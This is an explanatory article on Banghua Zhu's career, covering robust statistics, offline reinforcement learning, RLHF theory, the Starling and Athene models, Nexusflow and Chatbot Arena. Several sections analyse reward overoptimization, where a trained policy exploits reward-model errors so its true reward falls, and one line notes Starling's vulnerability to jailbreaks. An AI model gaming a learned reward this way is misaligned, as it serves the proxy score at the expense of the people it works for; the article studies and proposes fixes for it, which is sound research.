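# Banghua Zhu: his career from statistical theory to RLHF, Nexusflow and open AI infrastructure

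## Who is Banghua Zhu, and what did he work on before language models?

Banghua Zhu is a machine-learning researcher and the chief technology officer of RadixArk, a company that builds software for running and training large language models. The 2026 summit programme of SGLang, the open-source project on which the company builds, lists him in that role. RadixArk's May 2026 launch announcement on Business Wire names him and Ying Sheng as the founders. He is best known for his work on language models, both the theory of training them on human preferences and a series of open models and tools. He started out in mathematical statistics.

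Zhu graduated from Tsinghua University in 2018 with a degree in electrical and electronics engineering. In 2024 he completed a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Jiang's South China Morning Post report, *Nvidia taps 2 young Chinese AI experts to strengthen research*. His University of Washington ECE faculty profile, *Banghua Zhu*, lists Michael I. Jordan and Jiantao Jiao as his doctoral advisers. Before finishing his doctorate, he co-founded Nexusflow, a company that made AI agents for businesses. His homepage, *Banghua Zhu*, dates the founding to 2023 and lists that year's David J. Sakrison Memorial Prize, which Berkeley's department awards for outstanding doctoral research. In 2025, before RadixArk, he joined Nvidia as a principal research scientist. He also has an assistant professorship at the University of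 Washington, which the department said would begin in autumn 2025.

Much of Zhu's later work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, each action a system takes receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that it collects more reward. For a language model, an action is a response to a prompt. A programmer can write the reward for a board game in a line or two, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as learning from people's feedback instead of relying on a reward that an engineer has specified.

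Developers usually train a language model in three steps. They first train it on example answers written by people, so that it responds in roughly the right manner. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developers use those choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict how much people would like it. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its responses score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model the first step produced. The reward model is trained on a limited number of judgments, some of them careless, and reinforcement learning will exploit its errors. Zhu had already studied bad and missing data as a doctoral student, in settings unrelated to language.

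### Estimating from corrupted data

If someone tampers with a fraction ε of a dataset, even one extreme value can shift the ordinary average arbitrarily far. In *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019), Zhu, Jiao and the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt asked what must be true of the clean data for a good estimate to still be possible.

They measure corruption by total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The observed distribution lies within ε of the true one. Because the corruption does not average out, some error remains even with an infinite sample. Some assumption about the true distribution is also necessary, because two distributions can be almost identical in total variation and still have means a million apart if one has a tiny amount of probability far enough away.

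They assume resilience, a property Steinhardt defined in 2018 with Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant. A distribution is resilient if deleting any ε fraction of it, and rescaling what is left, moves its mean by at most ρ. Adult heights are resilient with a small ρ because removing even the tallest 5% barely changes the average. Personal wealth is not, because a few fortunes account for so much of the mean.

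What resilience buys follows from a short argument. Take two resilient distributions, p₁ and p₂, within ε of each other, and lay one curve over the other. The region under both curves holds at least 1 − ε of the probability of each. Rescale that common part so that it adds up to one, and call it r. Deleting at most an ε fraction of p₁ produces r, so the means of p₁ and r differ by at most ρ. Deleting at most an ε fraction of p₂ also produces r, so the means of p₂ and r differ by at most ρ as well. Hence

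|mean(p₁) − mean(p₂)| ≤ |mean(p₁) − mean(r)| + |mean(r) − mean(p₂)| ≤ 2ρ.

Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier papers had used this reasoning implicitly. They state it as a lemma and turn it into a general method. The estimator, which goes back to David Donoho and Richard Liu in 1988, finds the resilient distribution closest to the observed data and reports its mean. The true distribution is also resilient and lies within ε of the observed data. The chosen distribution is at least as close, so the two are at most 2ε apart. If both are resilient to deleting a 2ε fraction of their mass, the estimate is off by at most 2ρ. The tampered distribution doesn't need to be resilient, because the argument compares only the other two.

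Suppose exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and someone has altered 5% of them, so the estimator needs resilience at 10%. For any distribution with standard deviation σ, deleting a fraction η moves the mean by at most σ√(η/(1 − η)), here 10 × √(0.1/0.9), or about 3.3 points. The estimate is then within 6.7 points of the true mean, whatever the altered scores are. If each were changed to a million, the ordinary average would rise by about 50,000. Knowing more about the clean scores tightens the bound. If they follow a bell curve, deleting the top tenth moves the mean by just under 2 points, and an estimator that searches only among distributions this resilient is off by less than 4.

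The method fails on a finite sample because the sample sits on finitely many points, and a smooth distribution gives those points no probability. The total variation distance between the two therefore stays at its maximum however large the sample grows. Much of the paper deals with this problem. One remedy is a coarser distance, which compares the share of each distribution that lies beyond a threshold in a given direction and takes the largest difference over all directions and thresholds. Under this distance, a sample of n points in d dimensions approaches its source distribution at a rate of about √(d/n).

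The overlap argument no longer applies, because two distributions can be close in the coarser sense without overlapping. Zhu and colleagues replace it with what they call a mean-cross lemma. Along any direction, if you delete the top ε fraction of the distribution with the higher mean and the bottom ε fraction of the other, the two means meet or change order. Resilience means that neither mean moved by more than ρ, so they were at most 2ρ apart to begin with. About d/ε² samples are enough, up to constants, for the error to match what an infinite sample would allow.

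The other remedy is to enlarge the set of candidate distributions until it contains the clean sample. For data with a bounded k-th moment and a standardised covariance, this gives an error of order ε^(1−1/k) + √(d log d/n). The number of samples needed grows almost linearly with the dimension d, whereas the best previous general analysis required about d^1.5.

The word "generalized" in the title refers to tasks other than estimating averages. For an arbitrary loss, the paper requires that the best parameters for the whole distribution still do well after part of it is deleted, and that any parameters that do well on the remainder also do acceptably on the whole. In linear regression, under conditions on the fourth moments, this yields an excess error proportional to ε, the fraction of data corrupted, while an earlier method reached only √ε under the same conditions. With 1% of the data corrupted,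 the errors would be 0.01 and 0.1, constants aside. The paper also covers cases where every record is slightly off, as with a badly calibrated instrument, because total variation describes such errors poorly.

These results are mostly theorems about how much can be learned from a dataset. Finding the closest well-behaved distribution may take far too long to compute, and Zhu and colleagues give efficient algorithms for only some of their problems.

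### Learning from a fixed record of past actions

By 2021 Zhu was also working on offline reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy from a fixed set of past data, without being able to try new actions. The data he studied here were incomplete but had not been tampered with. For example, a hospital's treatment records show what happened to the patients who received each drug, but nobody can go back and prescribe differently. This work and his work on robust statistics can both be interpreted as seeking guarantees from data that one would not have chosen.

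The main paper here is *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), by Rashidinejad, Zhu, Cong Ma, Jiao and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. It starts from a split in the field between methods for two kinds of data. If the data come from an expert, a learner can copy the expert, and its shortfall against the best policy shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of records. If the data cover every action in every situation, standard methods work, but the shortfall shrinks more slowly, like 1/√N. Real datasets tend to fall somewhere in between, and the person holding one often does not know where.

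The paper places a dataset on that range using a single number, the concentrability coefficient C, which measures coverage, or how well the data represent the actions a good policy would take. For each pair of situation and action, the coefficient compares how often the pair would occur under the best policy with how often it occurs in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. When C = 1, all the data come from an expert. In the simplest problem, where the same choice is repeated many times, C is one over the share of records that show the best action, so C = 2 means half of them do and C = 10 means a tenth do. A finite C only requires the data to cover what the best policy would do, while older theory usually required them to cover what every possible policy would do, including terrible ones.

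The obvious rule for the repeated choice, taking the action with the best average in the records, can go badly wrong. For example, suppose there are 1,000 records with rewards between 0 and 1. The best action appears 950 times and always gives a reward of 0.5. Fifty other actions appear once each, and each gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. At least one of the fifty will almost certainly have given 1 in the records, so the rule picks an action whose true average is 0.25. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size from 500 up, there is a problem in which the best action makes up at least 90% of the data in expectation and the rule still does nearly 0.3 worse than the best action on average.

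Their remedy is pessimism, which scores an action by a low estimate of its value. The rule picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound:

observed average − √(log(2A/δ)/(2n)),

where n is how often the action appears, A is the number of actions, and δ sets how cautious the bound is. With δ = 1/1,000 in the example, the penalty on an action seen once is about 2.4, so the lucky one scores −1.4. The best action has a penalty of about 0.08 and scores 0.42, which wins easily.

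The rule picks the action with the highest lower bound, so when the bounds hold, the chosen action is worth at least as much as the best action's lower bound. That lower bound is below the best action's true value by at most twice its penalty. Since the best action appears about N/C times in the data, the shortfall is at most of order √(C/N). This bound doesn't depend on how well the data cover the bad actions. The same argument works for comparison with any action the data cover, so if the records never include the best treatment, the guarantee still holds relative to the best one they do include.

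For the repeated choice, though, pessimism is not always the best approach. The table compares the rule with the best that any method could guarantee in the worst case. S is the number of situations. The rates leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on how far ahead the learner must look.

| Problem | Shortfall of the pessimistic rule | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| One repeated choice, C of 2 or more | √(C/N) | √(C/N) |
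| One repeated choice, C between 1 and 2 | √(C/N) | exponentially small in N |
| Separate choices in two or more situations | √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N | the same |
| Sequences of choices, C within about 1/N of 1 | S/N | S/N |
| Sequences of choices, larger C | √(SC/N) | √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N |

In the second row, the pessimistic rule does worse than copying the most frequent action. If C is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data on average, so a learner who knows this can pick whatever appears most often. At C = 1.5 with 100 records, copying has a shortfall of at most 0.003, while √(C/N) is about 0.12. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting makes the pessimistic rule optimal at both C = 1.5 and C = 6. A very heavy penalty turns the rule into copying, and a very light one turns it back into picking the best average. The result surprised them somewhat,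 because the opposite rule, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, is optimal for the corresponding online problem, where the learner can still experiment.

With a second situation, pessimism does better than copying. Its shortfall now matches the lower limit for every C, without requiring C to be known, and moves smoothly from the 1/N rate of imitation to the 1/√N rate of ordinary offline learning as C increases. Copying fails because, even when overall coverage is good, most of the records for some situations can show a poor action. With C = 1.2, its shortfall on some problems stays at 0.2 or more however much data there is. The exponential rates also disappear, because some situations are rare, and the loss from those where the best action is missing from the records falls only as 1/N.

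In the full problem, where each action also changes which situation comes next, the rule subtracts the penalty every time it updates its estimate of a situation's value. The last row of the table shows that the two rates agree once C is clearly above 1, say 1.1, but not between there and the near-expert case. Zhu and his coauthors conjectured that the rule is optimal in that range too and that the gap came from their proof, since errors in one step's estimate feed into the next and make the analysis much harder. They closed the gap in a small three-step example. The proof also calls for more data than the lower limit when the learner has to look far ahead, but they expected a sharper penalty to fix this.

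All of this assumes a finite list of situations and actions, with counts for each. A language model's responses hardly ever repeat word for word, so counting them doesn't measure coverage. When Zhu applied pessimism to human preferences, in a method called pessimistic MLE, he had to measure coverage another way.

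## What did he prove about learning from human preferences?

When someone compares two answers, their choice shows which one they like better but not by how much, and they might choose differently on another day. Turning such choices into rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the one that RLHF developers had already adopted, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If responses a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), then

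P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first option's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

They also assume that the reward is linear. Each pair of prompt and response has d numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. For a language model, the features usually come from the network with its last layer removed. Learning the reward then means learning the d weights, although real training adjusts the features too. The usual method, the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

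With n comparisons, the MLE's error is at most of order √(d/n), so four times as much data halves this bound. The error here is the root mean square, over all pairs in the dataset, of the difference between the estimated and true reward gaps. The bound's constant factor grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because the size of a gap is hard to estimate from people's choices when one response nearly always wins. Earlier work on ranking had similar bounds. The paper's newer results are about training a policy on the estimated rewards.

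### How a good estimate can give a bad policy

The error is an average over the pairs that people compared, so it can be tiny even when the estimated reward of a rarely compared response is badly wrong. Zhu and his coauthors show this with an example of four actions, in which the true weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second.

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward |
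|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | w₁ + w₂ |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1 | w₁ |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | w₂ |

Of the n comparisons, all but one are between actions 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature, so they give a good estimate of w₂. The remaining comparison, between actions 2 and 3, is the only evidence about w₁. Action 2 is worse by 1, but it wins 27% of the time, and when it does, the MLE makes w₁ positive. Actions 1 and 2 then score above the other two, and a policy that takes the highest-scoring action earns at least 1 less reward than action 4 would.

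A 27% chance of losing at least 1 means an average loss of about 0.27. The theorem uses a more conservative figure of 0.1 for every n above 1, though the printed proof assumes n above 500. Extra data doesn't help, because it all goes to the first pair. The measured error still shrinks as n grows, because the one bad gap has a weight of only 1/n in the average.

The remedy is pessimism, which Zhu had already used in offline reinforcement learning. Pessimistic MLE considers all the weights that fit the comparisons about as well as the MLE does. It scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of them would give it, then picks the policy with the best score. For a single action with features φ, the score is

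w·φ − c√(d/n) · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ),

where w is the MLE, c sets how cautious the method is, and the matrix Σ records how much the compared pairs differed in each feature. The last factor replaces the counts of the earlier work as a measure of coverage. In the example, the penalty on action 4 shrinks like 1/√n, because nearly every comparison bears on the second feature. The penalties on actions 1 and 2 stay about the same size however large n is. The loss of the pessimistic policy therefore shrinks like 1/√n.

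The data cover action 4, even though nobody compared it with another action, because the gap between actions 1 and 2 reveals its value. This kind of inference is how the method can handle language.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat pessimistic MLE in the worst case by more than a constant factor, as long as the data cover the best policy. They simulated the four-action problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. As the number of comparisons grew, the MLE's weights became more accurate but its policy did not improve, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

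### Rankings, pairs and the penalty for moving away

Developers often ask people to rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and fitted the reward model to those. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The method treats the pairs as separate comparisons, although they all come from one person's ranking.

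The alternative is to fit the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry-Luce to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. Zhu and his coauthors prove that both estimators approach the true weights, but that fitting the full ranking is more efficient than InstructGPT's pairwise method once there is enough data. In simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, the full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine. Their finite-sample bound is worse for full rankings, by a factor of about K² for K responses, but they think this comes from a loose proof. Zhu later used the full-ranking version for the reward model of Starling, an open chat model.

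The 2023 analysis also extends to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from people's actions rather than from their comparisons of options. The paper gives the first bound on how much data the method's common max-entropy version needs.

The theory is harder to apply to neural networks. When the reward isn't linear, part of the error bound remains no matter how much data there is, and the set of plausible weights is difficult to compute. But InstructGPT's training already penalised the policy for moving away from the original model. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a form of pessimism, because the data are likely to cover responses that the original model would give. They offer this as a rationale but don't prove it, and the policies in their proofs have no such penalty.

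### Why reward models get worse with more training

Developers had run into two problems with reward models. The first was reward overfitting, in which training beyond a single pass over the data could worsen a reward model's predictions on comparisons outside the training data. The second was reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that as a policy is trained to increase its learned reward and moves away from the original model, its true reward first rises and then falls. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces both problems to pairs of responses that people rarely compare.

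Suppose option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have 0. People compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once. The thousand comparisons put the estimated gap between options 1 and 2 close to its true value. The single result for options 1 and 3 is most probable if the winner always wins, so under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula the MLE of the gap between their rewards is infinite.

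Option 1 wins the single comparison 73% of the time, and a policy trained on the resulting rewards makes the right choice even though option 1's lead is far too large. The other 27% of the time, option 3 gets the infinite lead and the policy picks an option worth nothing. With twenty such options, each compared once with option 1, the chance that at least one of them wins is 99.8%. In actual training the gap stays finite, but each extra pass widens it, which is why the damage appears only after the first pass or so.

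Stopping early helps for a related reason. If all the rewards start out equal, after one training step each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 has about 460 more wins than losses, while option 3 can have at most one more. But a single step may also leave the rewards of well-studied options far from their true values.

Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) tries to keep training on the common pairs without being misled by the rare ones. Each comparison starts with a label y, which is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each pass, the algorithm changes the label as well as the reward model:

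y ← (1 − β)y + β·(predicted probability).

The predicted probability is the reward model's current estimate of the chance that the first response would win, and β sets how fast the labels move toward it. For a pair seen once, the rewards have barely moved from their equal starting values, so the prediction is still close to one half. With β = 0.7, a label of 1 becomes 0.65, then about 0.55, then 0.51. A label near one half keeps the two rewards close. The rewards move much faster for a pair seen a thousand times, and if β is small enough, the prediction reaches the true 73% win rate before the labels have changed much.

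The algorithm has to stop before it fully converges. The paper's appendix proves that at full convergence, every label becomes one half and all the rewards become equal. The algorithm works only because the common pairs settle first. A second version avoids this flaw in theory, but it performed worse in preliminary experiments.

### How well did it work?

The first tests used bandit problems, which are repeated choices among fixed options, with 60 comparisons spread over 10 or 20 options. The MLE overfitted and then overoptimized. With IDS, the error on fresh comparisons kept falling, and the policy reached the best reward.

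Pessimistic MLE did badly here, overfitting and overoptimizing like the ordinary MLE. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unbounded rewards might be the reason. The 2023 theorem requires the weights to stay within a fixed range, but these tests set no limit on them, and subtracting a finite penalty can't stop an estimate from growing without bound. This explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun the test with bounded rewards. They also used only one random seed, to keep the plot clean. More seeds would have been useful because, as they noted, the results depend heavily on which comparisons happen to be in the sample.

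The language-model tests used HH, a dataset of human judgments about which answers are more helpful or harmless. Asking people to judge every new response would have been expensive, so Zhu and his coauthors used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They relabelled the comparisons with it and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. The MLE began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the error under IDS kept falling.

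They next trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method. The true reward kept rising with IDS but began to fall within a few thousand steps with the MLE. On a second dataset, of summaries, the MLE's accuracy hardly dropped, but the policies still differed significantly in reward.

These results are encouraging, though the models were small even for 2024. The stand-in judge also produced its labels with the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, so the experiment doesn't test whether people choose that way. The convergence theorem for IDS needs β times the number of label updates to stay far below 1, but the language-model runs used β = 0.7, so the theorem can't explain why they succeeded.

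The analysis also treats bad labels as random noise. Suppose raters consistently prefer longer answers, even when the extra length adds nothing. Such comparisons may be very common in the data, and IDS would learn that preference. Zhu and his coauthors acknowledge that such bias may contribute to both problems.

### Is it enough to stay close to the original model?

The usual penalty for moving away from the original model is the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is than the original model to give a response, averaged over the new policy's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that this penalty can be too weak for the purpose Zhu and his coauthors proposed in 2023.

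In rough terms, the original model in their example gives a safe answer half the time, answer A and answer B once in 200 times each, and worthless answers otherwise. The safe answer is worth 0.5. One of A and B is worth 1 and the other 0, but the developers don't know which. In a dataset of 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither A nor B appears. The reward model may then favour B when A is better.

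The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each answer by its original probability times exp(reward/β). With β = 0.1, the weights are about 110 for B and 74 for the safe answer. The policy gives the worthless answer B about 60% of the time, and its average reward is 0.2. Always giving the safe answer would yield 0.5. B is about 120 times more likely than it was originally, but the penalty depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 4.8, so the penalty is too small to prevent the shift.

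Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. With the same β, their formula gives B only about 3% of the time and the safe answer 93%. A stronger KL penalty would also fix this example, but they construct a harder one in which no KL penalty works, however strong or weak. Their method, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. Pessimistic MLE has a guarantee of that kind too, but Huang and colleagues point out that it holds for linear models and doesn't carry over directly to large language models. χPO is hard to tune in practice because the ideal β depends on quantities nobody knows in advance.

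*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It proves that plain estimates, without pessimism, are good enough when training includes a KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty never makes a response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the original model did, so data from the original model cover every policy worth considering. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in ordinary offline learning.

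The two results can both be true because they score policies differently. Huang and colleagues count only the true reward. Wu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from it, so a policy isn't marked down for staying near the original model. Wu and colleagues' bound for online learning, in which new comparisons arrive during training, contains a factor of exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is of little use when the penalty is weak.

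Work from 2026 supports this reading. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows that the plain estimate can fail when the penalty is weak and many actions are rare, while the pessimistic one does not. These conditions are close to those in Zhu's three-option example. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) also describes pessimism as provably beneficial under a KL penalty. The 2023 paper's main claim, that a policy trained on a fixed dataset should use lower estimates for actions the data barely cover, has held up well, but its suggestion that the usual penalty already does this is true only in some cases.

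Zhang and Ying (2024) tried to avoid the problem by doing without a learned reward model. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* cites Zhu's 2024 result on overfitting as one of the drawbacks of such models. In their method, an algorithm changes the policy slightly, people compare what the two versions do, and the algorithm moves the policy in the direction they prefer. The method did better than DPO and standard RLHF in their simulations, but it needs people to keep making comparisons throughout training.

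A less drastic option is to keep the reward model and collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that responses that were once rare become common in the data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with a stand-in judge, much as Zhu and his coauthors had done. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three, and it never disappeared completely.

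## What did he build with Berkeley colleagues, LMSYS and Nexusflow?

In November 2023, Zhu and four Berkeley colleagues (Evan Frick, Tianhao Wu, Hanlin Zhu and Jiao) released the chat model Starling-7B, along with its training data and reward model. The chat model has 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The preferences used in its training came from GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, rather than from people.

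This approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It is cheaper and faster than paying people to compare answers, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2024) found that it could work about as well. But it trains the language model on another model's judgments, which may differ from users' preferences.

### From GPT-4's rankings to a chat model

The training data, called Nectar, consist of 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The responses came from GPT-4, versions of GPT-3.5, and smaller open models. GPT-4 ranked the seven responses to each prompt, which gave 21 pairwise comparisons per prompt and 3.8 million in total.

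GPT-4 tended to favour whichever responses came first or second. To counter this, Zhu and his coauthors had it compare responses in random pairs, a technique that Devine (2024) borrowed for a multilingual dataset in *Are You Sure?*. But GPT-4 ranked each Nectar set only once, and Devine found that its rankings could change a lot when repeated. When he had GPT-4 rank his own sets five times, only 8.4% of the top responses came top every time. Many of the responses were probably of similar quality, so some disagreement is natural. Still, training on the most consistently ranked half of his data did at least as well as training on all of it in five of six languages.

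Starling uses Zhu's theory most directly in its reward model. In *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe replacing the last layer of Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, with a linear layer that outputs a single score. They then fitted the model to the rankings with the full-ranking maximum likelihood estimator from the 2023 theory paper, without the pessimistic penalty.

For the last step, they used a method called advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) to train Openchat 3.5, an existing open chat model, to score well. Zhu had developed APA as a research intern at Microsoft. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm.

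A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The advantage of a token is how much more reward the model can expect if it writes that token than if it continues as it usually would. For each token in a sampled response, APA tries to make this quantity small:

(log new probability − log original probability − advantage/λ)².

APA's loss is zero when the new probability equals the original probability times exp(advantage/λ). With λ = 0.1, a token with an advantage of 0.1 should become about 2.7 times as likely as it was, and one with an advantage of −0.1 about a third as likely. A larger λ keeps the model closer to where it started. The exact solution also has a factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, but APA treats this factor as 1.

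PPO has much the same target, but it uses the ratio of the new probability to the one from the previous round of training, and cuts the ratio off when it moves too far. This leaves more settings to tune. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, APA reached higher rewards than PPO from the same number of samples and had fewer sudden collapses. APA's pull towards the original model is the part of Starling that most resembles pessimism.

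### How good was Starling?

Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, reported these scores:

| Test | Openchat 3.5 (before) | Starling-7B (after) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversation, out of 10 | 7.81 | 8.09 | 7.94 | 8.99 |
| AlpacaEval, following instructions, % | 88.51 | 91.99 | 89.37 | 95.28 |
| MMLU, knowledge, % | 64.3 | 63.9 | 70 | 86.4 |

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than Starling on MT-Bench. But GPT-4 judged the first two tests and also supplied the training preferences, so the gains partly show that Starling had learned to produce responses that GPT-4 rates highly. Starling's score fell slightly on the knowledge test, which has fixed answers. Zhu and his coauthors acknowledged that the training mainly improved the style of the responses, and that people's preferences might differ from GPT-4's.

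They also admitted that Starling could be wordy, made things up, was weak at reasoning and mathematics, and was vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They warned that the reward model probably had the same bias as GPT-4 toward longer responses and certain formats.

Zhu, Frick and colleagues followed with Starling-LM-7B-beta, which they trained using a reward model with 34 billion parameters. *Starling-RM-34B* reports that, on a sample of human votes, this reward model scored the response people preferred higher 81% of the time, up from 76% for the first reward model. It had evidently learned a good deal about human preferences from GPT-4's rankings. But *Starling-LM-7B-beta* reports that the team went back to PPO to train the policy, and the MT-Bench score rose only to 8.12.

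The beta model did less well in other languages. Devine had GPT-4 rank seven models' responses to prompts in 62 languages, and the beta model came second to last, just ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Starling had been trained to write responses that GPT-4 would prefer, but Nectar contains only English, so GPT-4 did not favor its responses in other languages.

### Nexusflow and software tools

The Starling licence forbids using the model to compete with OpenAI. That restriction is awkward for a company that wants to sell AI to businesses, and Zhu was by then part of one, Nexusflow. It had launched publicly in September 2023 with $10.6 million in seed funding, in a round led by the investment firm Point72 Ventures.

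Accounts of who founded Nexusflow differ. The company's funding announcement names Jiao, who became chief executive, the Berkeley professor Kurt Keutzer, and Jian Zhang, formerly a machine-learning director at the chip company SambaNova. SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI cybersecurity startup Nexusflow raises $10.6M* (2023) gives the same three names. Zhu writes on his homepage that he co-founded the company, and zhangxinyue (2025), in *Chinese AI Talent in Spotlight as Nvidia and Meta Escalate Talent War*, calls him and Jiao co-founders. The later use of the title may be broader. Nexusflow does list him among the developers of Starling-beta and the later Athene-70B.

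Nexusflow's first market was cybersecurity. Security staff use many separate programs, and the company wanted a model to operate them from requests typed in plain English. This requires function calling, in which a model turns a request such as "block this address" into a command, which is useless unless the name and every input are correct.

The company's first model for this, NexusRaven, had 13 billion parameters and was based on Code Llama, Meta's open model for programming. Nexusflow advertised 95% accuracy on widely used security software, against 64% for GPT-4. According to the abstract of the accompanying paper, *NexusRaven*, the model on its own only matched GPT-3.5, and it overtook GPT-4 when combined with a system that retrieves worked examples for each request. That is a sensible way to build a product, but the advertised comparison was probably not between the two models alone.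 SecurityWeek noted that the first version handled only single requests, not longer exchanges.

NexusRaven-V2 followed in December 2023. Nexusflow reported that the model succeeded up to 7% more often than GPT-4 on human-compiled tests of general software tools. Unlike Starling, it was trained without data from GPT-4 or other proprietary models, so customers could adapt it and own the result. Nexusflow later broadened its aim from security to agents for business workflows in general. It also returned to chat models, which it promoted with two rankings that Zhu had helped develop.

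### Chatbot Arena and its automatic substitute

Chatbot Arena came from LMSYS, a research group that Berkeley students and staff started in 2023 with colleagues at other universities. A visitor to its website types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names.

Chatbot Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula as in Zhu's theory of reward learning, except that each score belongs to a whole model instead of a single response. A lead of 100 points on the Arena's scale means winning about 64% of the time. The 2024 paper describing the platform reported more than 240,000 votes. Wei-Lin Chiang is the first of its eleven authors, and Zhu is the eighth.

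Collecting enough votes on a new model takes days or weeks. Arena-Hard-Auto, which Tianle Li, Chiang, Frick, Zhu and others introduced in 2024, replaces the voters with a language model. It uses 500 difficult prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. A version of GPT-4 compares each of a model's answers with one from an older GPT-4, which serves as a fixed baseline, and rates it on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. The paper, on which Zhu is sixth of eight authors, reported a 98.6% correlation with rankings based on human votes.

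His homepage describes him as a core contributor to both projects. The author lists support a real contribution, but his name appears in the middle, which in machine learning usually means that other people led the work.

Nexusflow released Athene-70B in July 2024. It built the model by using RLHF to further train Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. *Athene-Llama3-70B* (Frick, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model's score on Arena-Hard, an automatic test, rose from 46.6% to 77.8%, close to GPT-4o's 79.2%. A 31-point gain without training a new model from scratch is impressive, though some of it may come from style, since the Starling team had written about GPT-4's tendency to favor long answers.

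In November 2024 the company released Athene-V2-Chat, this time built on Qwen 2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nexusflow's *Athene-V2-Chat-72B* described it as equal to GPT-4o across benchmarks and as the best open model on Chatbot Arena at the time. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a collection of results for 72 models, it ranks third with a score of 0.716, behind two of OpenAI's reasoning models, and the next two models are within 0.002 of it. The Qwen model scores 0.668, so the further training added 0.048, much less than it had for Athene-70B.

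These results are from 2024. GPT-4o, which Nexusflow used for comparison, is now more than two years old, and neither Starling nor Athene would rank near the top today.

### Can a benchmark pick a good reward model?

Both Starling and Athene depended on choosing a good reward model, and the only sure test of one is to train a language model with it and have people judge the result. That is slow and expensive, so developers use benchmarks that measure how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. *RewardBench*, from the research institute Ai2, introduced the first such benchmark and ranked both Starling reward models in the overall top five at launch.

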